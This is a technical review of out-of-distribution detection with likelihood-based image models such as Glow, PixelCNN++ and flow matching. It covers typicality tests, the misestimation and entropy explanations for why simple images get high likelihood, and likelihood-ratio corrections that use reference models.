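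Flagging every point within a distance of 50 from the origin causes almost no false alarms. The origin isn't inherently OOD, but flagging this region is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that OOD inputs land there. A one-sided threshold on p(x) cannot do this, because it accepts the densest points first.

### The typicality test

For a Gaussian, the detector could measure the radius directly. A neural-network model has no such simple geometry, so Nalisnick and colleagues use the typical set, an older idea from information theory. An input is typical if its negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy H(p):

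$$\left|-\log p(x) - H(p)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

In the Gaussian example, the entropy is (D/2)(1 + log 2π) and the negative log-density is (D/2) log 2π + ½‖x‖². Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\tfrac12\left|\,\|x\|^2 - D\,\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

which describes a shell around the radius √D. The general test uses only the value of the log-density, so it works for any model that can compute a likelihood.

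For a batch of M inputs, the detection score is the distance between the batch's average negative log-density and the entropy of p. If the batch comes from p, this distance shrinks as M grows, by the law of large numbers. An OOD batch usually has a different average, and the difference is easier to detect in larger batches. For example, if the ID and OOD means differ by one standard deviation of the negative log-density of a single ID input, they differ by five standard deviations of the average over 25 ID inputs.

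Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging the negative log-likelihood of the training images. In most of their comparisons, this worked better than averaging over samples generated by the model, although the latter seems closer to the definition. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out in-distribution images, compute each batch's score, and take the 99th percentile.

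The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged with Glow.

| Training data (ID) | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

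With batches of ten, the typicality test detected the SVHN house numbers that a one-sided threshold had accepted. However, an ordinary t-test for a difference in mean likelihood did about as well. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 44% of the pairs of SVHN images and all of the larger SVHN batches. Most of the improvement seems to come from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and from averaging over a batch. Both would help even if the theory of typical sets did not apply to images.

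Averaging likelihoods over a batch can't help detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images when their average matches that of in-distribution images. Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, and the CIFAR-10 average was even closer to the estimated entropy than the average for the test faces. No threshold on the distance from that entropy could reject the CIFAR-10 images while accepting the faces. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, a test based on this distance flagged only 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same data, the test flagged 99% of two-image NotMNIST batches, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

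A detector also rarely receives batches in which every input is OOD. One OOD image among nine ID images moves the batch's average score by only a tenth of the difference between that image's score and the ID images' average.

### Typicality for a single image

With a single input, the test becomes a two-sided threshold that flags both unusually low and unusually high likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues tested it on the flow-matching models whose likelihood results appear above. Wang, Dai and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and measured the distance from the ID median instead of the mean. The AUROCs were as follows.

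| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | Flow matching, one-sided | Flow matching, typicality | PixelCNN++, one-sided | PixelCNN++, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | – | – |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | – | – |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
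| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

Typicality greatly improves detection in the two comparisons where house numbers are the out-of-distribution data. In most of the others it does somewhat worse than the plain likelihood, because it also flags in-distribution images with high likelihoods. For the flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, it does worse than chance on CelebA.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the faces are more typical of the CIFAR-10 model than CIFAR-10 images are. This happens when the two sets of likelihoods have similar averages but the OOD likelihoods are less spread out. If both are Gaussian with the same mean and the OOD standard deviation is s times the ID standard deviation, the AUROC of the typicality score is (2/π) arctan(s). This equals 0.5 when s = 1 and falls to 0.42 when s = 0.78. Bomatter and colleagues give the same explanation for CelebA, whose likelihoods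 overlap strongly with those of CIFAR-10 and are more concentrated.

The large spread of the CIFAR-10 likelihoods also undermines the comparison with a Gaussian. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of the samples has a standard deviation of 39 nats, and the log-density at the origin is 39 standard deviations above the average. For CIFAR-10 images, Jagwani and colleagues measured a standard deviation in log-likelihood of about 0.58 bpd, or roughly 1,200 nats. Under those likelihoods, natural images do not fill a thin shell. Wang and colleagues write that they know of concentration results only for special classes of distribution, which do not generally include image distributions.

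The typicality score misjudges simple ID images most. In the comparison with SVHN, plain CIFAR-10 images with constant backgrounds had the highest likelihoods, and the typicality score ranked them as more out-of-distribution than every SVHN image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, typicality raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69. The AUROC rose from 0.19 to 0.69 for reduced contrast and from 0.20 to 0.68 for Gaussian blur, but reached only 0.48 for fog and 0.44 for JPEG compression.

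An input can also have a perfectly typical log-density and still be obviously wrong. Wang and colleagues construct a noise vector by repeating two numbers whose squares sum to 2. Its squared length is exactly D, so it lies on the Gaussian's shell and its typicality score is zero, even though the repetition is easy to see.

Typicality also depends on the coordinates. For x drawn from N(0, 1), the most typical inputs are x = −1 and x = 1. Recording the same inputs as y = exp(x) moves the most typical ones to x = −2.41 and x = 0.41. In coordinates that make the ID data uniform, every input is exactly typical.

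### The case for misestimation

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects typicality as an explanation of the image results and attributes them to errors in the learned density. Its argument starts from a limit on all detectors.

A detection score reduces an image of thousands of numbers to one number, so many different images share a score. Moving probability among those images produces a different distribution without changing how often each score occurs. The detector can't distinguish this distribution from the in-distribution data, because it flags the same share of both at every threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a distribution exists for every score that meets a weak condition, which excludes scores from which the input could be recovered.

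If we move every sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin, each sample keeps the same log-density under that Gaussian. The log-densities therefore can't reveal the change, and neither can a typicality test, because it uses only the log-density.

Detection may still work in practice despite the theorem, because the undetectable distributions may never arise. But anyone who claims good detection has to name the OOD distributions the claim covers. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in practice with detectors based on the features of image classifiers. For one such network, they selected the 32 feature directions that best exposed one OOD dataset. This improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of two others.

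The typicality explanation assumes that the *true* CIFAR-10 density is high on house numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that house numbers would then lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, the region where its density is positive. No test can perfectly separate two distributions with overlapping supports. A wrong model might also detect better than the right one. In the earlier example with N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), the true density had an AUROC of 0.635. The density of a badly wrong model, N(−3, 1), falls from left to right across nearly all inputs, so it reaches the optimum of 0.760.

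They confirmed this with images by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, so its density was known exactly. A second Glow, trained for only 50 epochs on 40,000 samples from the first, reached 3.67 bits per dimension on test samples, compared with 3.45 for the true model. Yet it separated those samples from CelebA slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density.

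These odd consequences don't refute the typicality explanation. They also follow from the Neyman–Pearson lemma whenever ID and OOD inputs overlap, and the unavoidable error may be far too small to measure.

Another objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If many coins each land heads with probability 0.75, the single most likely sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so a small set with nearly all the mass needn't exclude all heads. This objection seems right, though limited. Bishop's high-density region, the smallest with a given mass, always includes the densest point, so a reason to exclude that point has to come from a belief about where OOD inputs fall.

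Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is that house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. They argue that even an infinite supply of animal and vehicle photographs would not contain one. The true density on house numbers would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect them all. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested.

A nearly perfect model could still give OOD images higher probability than ID images. Suppose the ID data are uniform over a million possible images and the OOD data over 10,000 others, and a model puts 1% of its probability on the OOD images, spread evenly. Each ID image then has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each OOD image has 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood of ID test images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are still ID images. With 100 OOD images instead of 10,000, misplacing 0.01% of the probability is enough.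 House numbers may be such a small group, since far fewer pixel combinations make a smooth image than a textured one.

On this view, typicality works on SVHN because it compensates for a known error in the model. The model gives OOD images likelihoods that are too high, so they lie far from the ID average. Wang and colleagues doubted that deep models caused the reversed ranking, because a multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels also reverses it, with an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so misestimation could explain its failure equally well.

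### Where the two arguments meet

Zhang and colleagues accept the change-of-variables formula, as Le Lan and Dinh do, but reply that an invertible map can't move a point into or out of the support. A point with zero density has zero density in all coordinates, so no map can rank it above an in-distribution input. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, and they doubt that anyone's intuition about supports is reliable in so many dimensions.

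Adding noise doesn't by itself stop a density threshold from rejecting OOD inputs. If ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, noise with standard deviation 0.01 makes the density at 2 positive, but only about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so a threshold would still easily reject an input there in any ordinary coordinates.

Average log-likelihoods give a more exact statement of the disagreement. Under a perfect model, the average negative log-likelihood is H(p) for ID inputs and H(q) + KL(q‖p) for OOD inputs. OOD inputs therefore have the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

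$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < H(p) - H(q).$$

The divergence on the left is the same in all coordinates, while the entropy difference on the right depends on the coordinates. When the divergence is finite, a large enough entropy difference produces a reversal. If the supports are disjoint, the divergence is infinite and no change of coordinates can produce a reversal. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this kind of analysis and studies how manipulating entropy changes the gap between the two averages.

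Nobody can compute the divergence between the house numbers in SVHN and the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, because that distribution is unknown. An infinite divergence is plausible for house numbers but much less plausible for blurred or hazy photographs, since a camera can take such a picture of a truck. Misestimation may therefore explain the SVHN result better than the results on corrupted images.

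The coordinate argument applies in full to the density a detector actually uses. A continuous flow that starts from Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the distinction between zero and non-zero density that Zhang and colleagues rely on doesn't apply to it. Training can at best make the density of OOD images very low. Zhang and colleagues did this with PixelCNN++ by penalizing the likelihood of OOD images, without lowering the model's likelihood on ID images. The same kind of network can therefore fit the training data equally well with or without the reversal, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training doesn't seem to avoid the reversal.

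## Why trained models give simple images high density

Models trained on CIFAR-10 give high density to house numbers, blurred photographs and single-colour images, all of which are simpler than most CIFAR-10 images. Some researchers explain this by properties of the datasets, such as entropy or pixel variance, and others by what networks learn about neighbouring pixels. Experiments from 2026 are strong evidence against the pixel-variance explanation. They also show that models give simpler images higher density even within a single dataset.

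### The entropy of a dataset

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the identity that splits an average negative log-likelihood into an entropy and a divergence. Let m be the density that the model has learned, and let p and q be the true densities of the ID and OOD data. The average is H(p) + KL(p‖m) for ID inputs and H(q) + KL(q‖m) for OOD inputs. Subtracting the first from the second gives the average lead of the ID inputs:

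$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log m] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + H(q) - H(p).$$

A detector that flags low likelihoods works only if this lead is positive. For a perfect model, the formula gives a negative lead when the entropy of the ID data exceeds that of the OOD data by more than the divergence, which is the earlier condition for a reversal.

Suppose that an ID input consists of 3,072 independent numbers from N(0, 1), that the OOD numbers have variance 0.8 instead, and that the model is perfect. Then KL(p‖m) is zero, and the other divergence is

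$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = \tfrac{3072}{2}\,(0.8 - 1 - \log 0.8) = 35.5 \text{ nats}.$$

The OOD entropy is lower by −(3072/2) log 0.8, or 342.7 nats. The average log-density of the ID inputs minus that of the OOD inputs is therefore 35.5 − 342.7 = −307.2 nats, so the OOD inputs score higher by 0.14 bpd. Yet the two sets are easy to tell apart, because ID inputs lie about 55.4 from the origin and OOD inputs about 49.6, each with a spread of less than 1.

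A higher average log-likelihood for OOD inputs doesn't guarantee that a typical OOD input has a higher log-likelihood than a typical ID input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that it does. If μ is the OOD average minus the ID average, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, a random OOD input has a higher log-likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, the standard deviations are 39 and 31 nats and μ is six times σ, so the probability is at least 97%, and its true value is almost exactly 1.

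Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and entropy is hard to estimate for data with as many dimensions as images. They infer that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN because it is more visually complex. Their inference is plausible, but the identity holds however well the model fits, so it can't be used to tell whether a given reversal comes from low entropy or from the model putting probability in the wrong place. They accept that poor fit may contribute.

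Entropy is a property of a dataset, whereas a detector scores single images. A dataset of slight variations on one cluttered photograph has low entropy, although every image in it is complex. A counting argument applies to single images. Suppose half of the in-distribution images come from 2^1000 equally likely plain images and the other half from 2^5000 equally likely detailed ones. Each plain image is then 2^4000 times as probable as each detailed one, and a perfect model would rank the plain images higher. The argument assumes that plain images make up a substantial share of the training data.

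### Pixel variance

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs only the means and variances of the pixels. They approximate log m(x) by a second-order expansion around a point x₀ and assume that x₀ is the mean of both datasets. The first-order terms then average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log m] \approx \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big[\nabla^2\log m(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\big],$$

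where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction from x₀, the dataset with less spread stays closer to the peak and gets the higher average. In the Gaussian example the formula is exact. The matrix of second derivatives is −I and the difference in covariance is −0.2 I, so the result is ½ × 0.2 × 3,072, or 307 nats again.

For constant-volume Glow, the version whose volume term is the same for every input, they worked out the expression for SVHN against CIFAR-10:

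$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

Here σ² is the variance of the base Gaussian, and the three α values depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The α values are squared, so they can't make any term negative, and SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. This would explain why neither averaging five models nor stopping training early removed the reversal.

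Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Other datasets fit this pattern. ImageNet has the largest variance of those they compared, and a model trained on it gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and SVHN than to ImageNet. But they describe the expansion as crude, since it is accurate only near x₀, the average image, which is a grey blur unlike any individual photograph.

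Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation by adding a little Gaussian noise to SVHN images. Glow then gave these images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, reversing the original ranking. The variance explanation predicts that SVHN would have kept nearly all of its advantage in likelihood, because the noise raised its variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), while the variance of CIFAR-10 is 0.06262.

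Lu and colleagues report a noise variance of 0.0064, but the 0.00004 rise in pixel variance fits a *standard deviation* of 0.0064, which is about 1.6 of the 255 grey levels. Noise with a variance of 0.0064 would have raised the pixel variance to about 0.057, which is still below the CIFAR-10 value. The result therefore counts against the variance explanation either way.

The test doesn't refute every second-order account. Reducing a dataset to one variance per colour channel fails because it hides how sensitive the density is to fine detail. Suppose that the density around a given image falls off in every direction like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.005. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 then lowers the log-density by ½(0.0064/0.005)², or 0.82 nats, per dimension. This is 1.18 bpd, more than SVHN's lead of 1.08 bpd in the 2018 experiments.

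The entropy explanation fits the noise test better. Independent noise of 1.6 grey levels has an entropy of about 2.75 bits per dimension (bpd), and the noisy dataset's entropy can't be lower than the noise's own. If we ignore clipping at black and white, no model can average below about 2.75 bpd on noisy SVHN. The 2018 Glow model averaged 2.39 bpd on clean SVHN and 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images, so the noise alone must close about a third of the difference. The texture already in the house-number images would close more of it.

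### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the internal workings of flow networks in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They mostly studied RealNVP, an earlier flow that uses the same kind of coupling layer as Glow. RealNVP and Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished it from SVHN with AUROCs of 0.060 and 0.055, respectively.

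A coupling layer copies the pixels x_a and uses them to shift and scale the others, x_b:

$$y_b = \big(x_b + t(x_a)\big)\,e^{s(x_a)}.$$

The sum of the s values is the layer's volume term, so training favours large s. But a large s also magnifies x_b + t(x_a), which pushes the noise vector away from the origin and lowers the base density. The layer can use a large s without this drop only if x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero, so −t(x_a) has to predict x_b, the pixels the layer is about to change, well.

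If a flow predicts a pixel with error r and the scaled error r e^s becomes an entry of the noise vector, the pixel contributes s − ½r²e^{2s} to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This contribution is largest when s = −log r, so the best s is 2.3 for an error of 0.1 and 4.6 for an error of 0.01. Making the error ten times smaller therefore adds 2.3 nats per pixel. Images that the network predicts well get high likelihood, even if they are unlike any in the training data.

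With the usual checkerboard pattern, the network predicts each changed pixel from the copied pixels around it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the changed pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. The values of s were largest in backgrounds and other patches of one colour, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is itself black, whether the image shows clothing or a digit.

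They also found a second way for the network to predict missing pixels, which they call co-adaptation. They replaced the checkerboard with layers that alternately changed the bottom half of the image using the top half, and the top half using the bottom. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the second and third layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly. This happened even for digits, although the top of an unfamiliar digit can't be guessed from its bottom. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top.

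Making both shortcuts harder to use improved the ranking. One change was a narrow bottleneck in the network that computes s and t, which kept the network from copying its input in detail. With FashionMNIST as the training data, a narrower bottleneck lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits without lowering that of clothing, so clothing received the higher likelihood. With CelebA as the training data, SVHN images still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces. A masking pattern that forced information through several layers before it could return to the same part of the image had similar effects on both pairs. These experiments are good evidence that the shortcuts contribute to the reversal, though restricting them did not always eliminate it.

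Continuous flows have no coupling layers, and Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to other flows. The formulas give some support for this. On the straight path between noise and data, x + (1 − t)v(x,t) is the network's guess at the clean image behind the noisy point x. If we call this guess x̂, then v = (x̂ − x)/(1 − t), and

$$\operatorname{div} v = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_i} - D\right).$$

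The sum measures how much each pixel of the guess depends on the same pixel of the noisy input. In a flat region, a network can remove noise by averaging over many neighbours, so each pixel has little influence on its own guess. If it averages over nine pixels, the derivative is 1/9. In a detailed region near the data, each guess has to depend more on its own pixel, and the derivative is closer to 1. The divergence is therefore more negative for flat images. The log-likelihood subtracts the integral of the divergence, so it is higher for these images. A network can learn to average over flat regions from almost any collection of photographs.

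### The same ranking in very different models

Lu and colleagues treat the house-number problem as one case of a wider tendency of models to give simple images high density. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also sorted the images by JPEG file size, from smallest to largest, because simple images compress well.

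The order by density closely matched the order by JPEG size, with a correlation of 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model, and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image one pixel at a time. A cruder measure of simplicity, based on differences between adjacent pixels, gave 0.55, 0.49 and 0.73 respectively. The models also agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.89 between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model. Lu and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, not on CIFAR-10, and enlarged the test images to fit. Enlarging blurs every image, so the exact figure may not carry over to a model trained at the original resolution.

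Lu and colleagues also tested I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that learn image features without generating images. They built a density-like score from each network's features and Jacobian, though this score need not come from a normalized density. The ranking of images by I-JEPA's score had a correlation of 0.58 with their ranking by JPEG size. DINOv2's ranking was nearly uncorrelated with those of the three generative models above (−0.07 to −0.02). Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the images caused this, because DINOv2 learned from much larger ones. On higher-resolution ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 agreed with the other models and with JPEG size about as well as those models did.

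In the most revealing experiments, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex ones. They then trained models on only the single lowest-density image, which was the same for all three original models. The table gives the correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images by density and the original model's ranking. Where there are two values, they come from different stages of training.

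| Training data | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Most complex tenth | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the counting argument. A perfect model of the most complex tenth should not give plain images high density, because that tenth contains none, yet all three models did. The local-prediction account explains this better. Even a cluttered photograph has small patches where neighbouring pixels match, and a network can learn from these to predict matching neighbours everywhere.

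Part of Glow's result after training on a single image comes from its architecture. An untrained Glow already orders images somewhat by simplicity, and its order had correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 with those of the single-image models. The iGPT result is more striking, because the untrained network showed no such preference, and training on one cluttered picture produced nearly the full ranking. PixelCNN++ lost the ranking when it trained on one image. Lu and colleagues think it fitted that picture's colours and textures too closely, and its top-ranked images did resemble the picture.

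There is less evidence for rectified flow, the straight-path form of flow matching. Rao and Moyer trained a model on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and used an ODE solver to compute the likelihoods of the other half, estimating the trace with two Gaussian probes. They show the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods along with their compressed file sizes, and the plain images clearly have the highest likelihoods. They don't report a correlation between likelihood and file size.

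Rao and Moyer's main experiment gives firmer support for the local-prediction account. To detect which images a flow-matching network had trained on, they measured the squared error between the network's average prediction for a noisy image and the original. The error grew roughly in proportion to the size of the JPEG file, so the network predicted plain images better than complex ones, as the account requires. Plain images therefore looked like training images whether or not they were. Dividing the error by the file size raised the AUROC for recognizing training images from 0.75 to 0.85.

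Diffusion models also have very dense regions that their samples don't reach. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that targets high density and found images with much higher likelihood than ordinary samples. Many of these looked like cartoons or blurred pictures, although the training data contained neither. The models gave high density to images simpler than any they were trained on, much as the models trained on complex images did.

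### The volume term and the noise vector

In a flow, a simple image can gain likelihood from the base density of its noise vector or from the volume term. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, emphasize the base density. They measure an image's complexity by its compressed size in JPEG2000 format, divided by the number of dimensions. They made plainer versions of CIFAR-10 images by averaging over blocks of pixels, and busier versions by adding noise. They ran these through five kinds of flow trained on the original images.

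The plainer an image was, the higher the base density of its noise vector, in all five flows. Three of the flows have a volume term that varies between inputs, and in these it rose too. Osada and colleagues account for both effects with an inequality:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\,(1-P) \le C_1\,e^{C(x)}.$$

Here C(x) is the complexity of the image, C₁ is a constant, and P is the probability of a small ball of radius ε around the noise vector. L is an upper bound on how much the flow can stretch distances near the image. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so either P or L must be large. A large P means the noise vector is in a dense region.

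The measurements are more convincing than the inequality, because Osada and colleagues inferred its general form from experiments and could derive a version of it only for images that follow a simple Gaussian distribution. L is also only an upper limit on stretching, so a larger L allows a larger volume term but does not guarantee one.

They use the same idea to explain why typicality tests on the noise vector fail for SVHN. In their view, a CIFAR-10 model would normally map a foreign image to a point well outside the shell where the noise vectors of in-distribution images lie. SVHN's house numbers are simple, so the model maps them closer to the origin, and they happen to land on the shell. A test based on distance from the origin got an AUROC of only 0.479. Much simpler images landed inside the shell, where the test could detect them. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody can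 observe where a house number would have landed if it were less simple.

Lu and colleagues found that the volume term determines how images rank by log-likelihood under Glow. For the CIFAR-10 test images, this ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking by volume term but only 0.588 with the ranking by base density. The base density does tend to rise with the log-likelihood, as Osada and colleagues would expect, but it varies too little to determine the ranking.

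If the noise vectors follow a standard Gaussian, their base log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. Jagwani and colleagues measured a standard deviation of roughly 1,200 nats for the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images, so nearly all of the variation would then have to come from the volume term.

In constant-volume Glow, however, the base density alone produces the reversal. PixelCNN++, which Osada and colleagues regard as a flow with a fixed volume term, also gives simple images higher density. Which term favors simple images therefore depends on the architecture, so neither term can be the underlying cause.

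### What the explanations leave open

Most of these accounts are compatible, because they explain different things. The main exception is the explanation by channel variance, which can't account for the effect of slight noise. The entropy identity gives the condition for a reversal, whatever its cause. Local prediction describes how a network can do well on datasets it has never seen, which in the identity means a small KL(q‖m) for any collection of smooth images. It also suggests how the misestimation that Zhang and colleagues blame could arise, since a rule like "neighbouring pixels match" assigns probability to smooth images of every kind. Serrà and colleagues' correction for image complexity and methods that add noise to manipulate entropy both try to exploit these regularities.

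None of this explains why training settles on such a solution, which the training objective does not require. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that has the same values on the training images but is arbitrarily high on any finite list of foreign images. The construction leaves the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability to tiny balls around the foreign ones. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so which one training favors must depend on the network and how it learns.

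RealNVP can also learn a different ranking, as PixelCNN++ did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another, and it separated every pair they tried. But the separation did not generalize to other datasets. A model trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

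A full theory would have to explain the results in the table of retrained models. The architecture can't be the whole cause, since untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ networks show almost no tendency to give simple images higher density. The content of the training data can't be the whole cause either, since the tendency remains when the simple images are removed from the data. Training on a single image produces the tendency in iGPT but not in PixelCNN++, though both learn by predicting pixels in sequence. Lu and colleagues call the cause an open problem.

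## Correcting the likelihood with a second model or a compressor

Even without knowing why models favour simple images, one can try to subtract the effect. If every image model gives smooth images high density, a reference that describes images in general will do so too. Let m(x) be the density under the trained model and r(x) the density under the reference. The detection score is

$$S(x) = \log r(x) - \log m(x),$$

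and higher values mark an input as more OOD. An image gets a low score only if the trained model predicts it much better than the reference does. If r were the true density of the OOD inputs and m that of the ID inputs, this would be the optimal likelihood ratio. In practice r is a stand-in, and the proposals differ mainly in what they use for it.

### What the reference has to get right

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why such ratios help. Both log-densities contain the entropy of the incoming data, so it cancels in the average. With p and q again the true densities of the ID and OOD data,

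$$\mathbb{E}_q[S] - \mathbb{E}_p[S] = \mathrm{KL}(q\|m) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|r).$$

Low entropy by itself therefore no longer makes an OOD dataset look more in-distribution. KL(p‖m) is small for a well-trained model, so OOD inputs get a higher average score than ID inputs if the reference fits the OOD inputs at least as well as the ID inputs. If the reference fits the OOD inputs much worse, the correction can fail or even turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

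The Gaussian example from the last section shows both outcomes. The 3,072 numbers in an input had variance 1 for ID inputs and 0.8 for OOD inputs, and the log-likelihood under a perfect model was 307 nats higher on average for the OOD inputs. With a reference of variance 0.9, the score is a constant minus the sum of squares divided by 18. OOD inputs score 34 nats higher on average, as they should, and the standard deviations of the ID and OOD scores are only about 4 nats.

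With a reference of variance 1.1, the score is a constant *plus* the sum of squares divided by 22, and OOD inputs score 28 nats lower. Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to the ID data would produce this reference, so noisy copies of the training data are not necessarily a good reference.

A reference r can also be too similar to m. The score is then close to zero for every input, and the ranking depends on small differences that may be mostly numerical error. With continuous flows, each log-density needs its own ODE solve, and it makes sense to use the same pixel noise and probe vector in both solves so that at least part of the random error cancels.

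### A background model or a model of all images

Ren and colleagues (2019) blamed the reversal on "background statistics", such as the number of black pixels around a handwritten digit. They treat an image as a background part x_b and a semantic part x_s that are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_b) p(x_s). For the reference they train a second model on damaged copies of the training images, in which a random draw for each pixel decides whether to perturb it. The damage should destroy the objects and leave the background statistics roughly intact. If both models then describe the background equally well,

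$$\log m(x) - \log r(x) \approx \log m(x_s) - \log r(x_s),$$

and only the semantic part counts.

The method needs no OOD images for training, but it needs a second model and two settings: the share of perturbed pixels and the strength of a penalty on the second model's weights. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, object that both models have to capture the background equally well, which nothing guarantees. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, doubt that every image divides into background and content. A photograph of a forest has no obvious division of this kind, unlike a digit on black. If the OOD images differ from the training images mainly in their background, the ratio cancels the difference that the detector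 should find.

Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) took a model of general images as the reference. They trained it on 80 million small pictures, and the score is

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{general}}(x) - \log m(x).$$

Such a large collection will contain some ID images, but in principle that does no harm. If a share π of the collection follows the ID density p and the rest follows g, the ratio of the general density to p is π + (1 − π) g(x)/p(x), which ranks inputs in the same order as g(x)/p(x).

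The harder requirement is that the collection cover the foreign inputs. Such a collection exists for small colour photographs, but there may be nothing comparable for jet-engine spectra or for tissue samples from one laboratory's microscope. If a foreign input is unlike everything in the collection, the general model fits it badly too, and KL(q‖r) grows.

### A compressor as the reference

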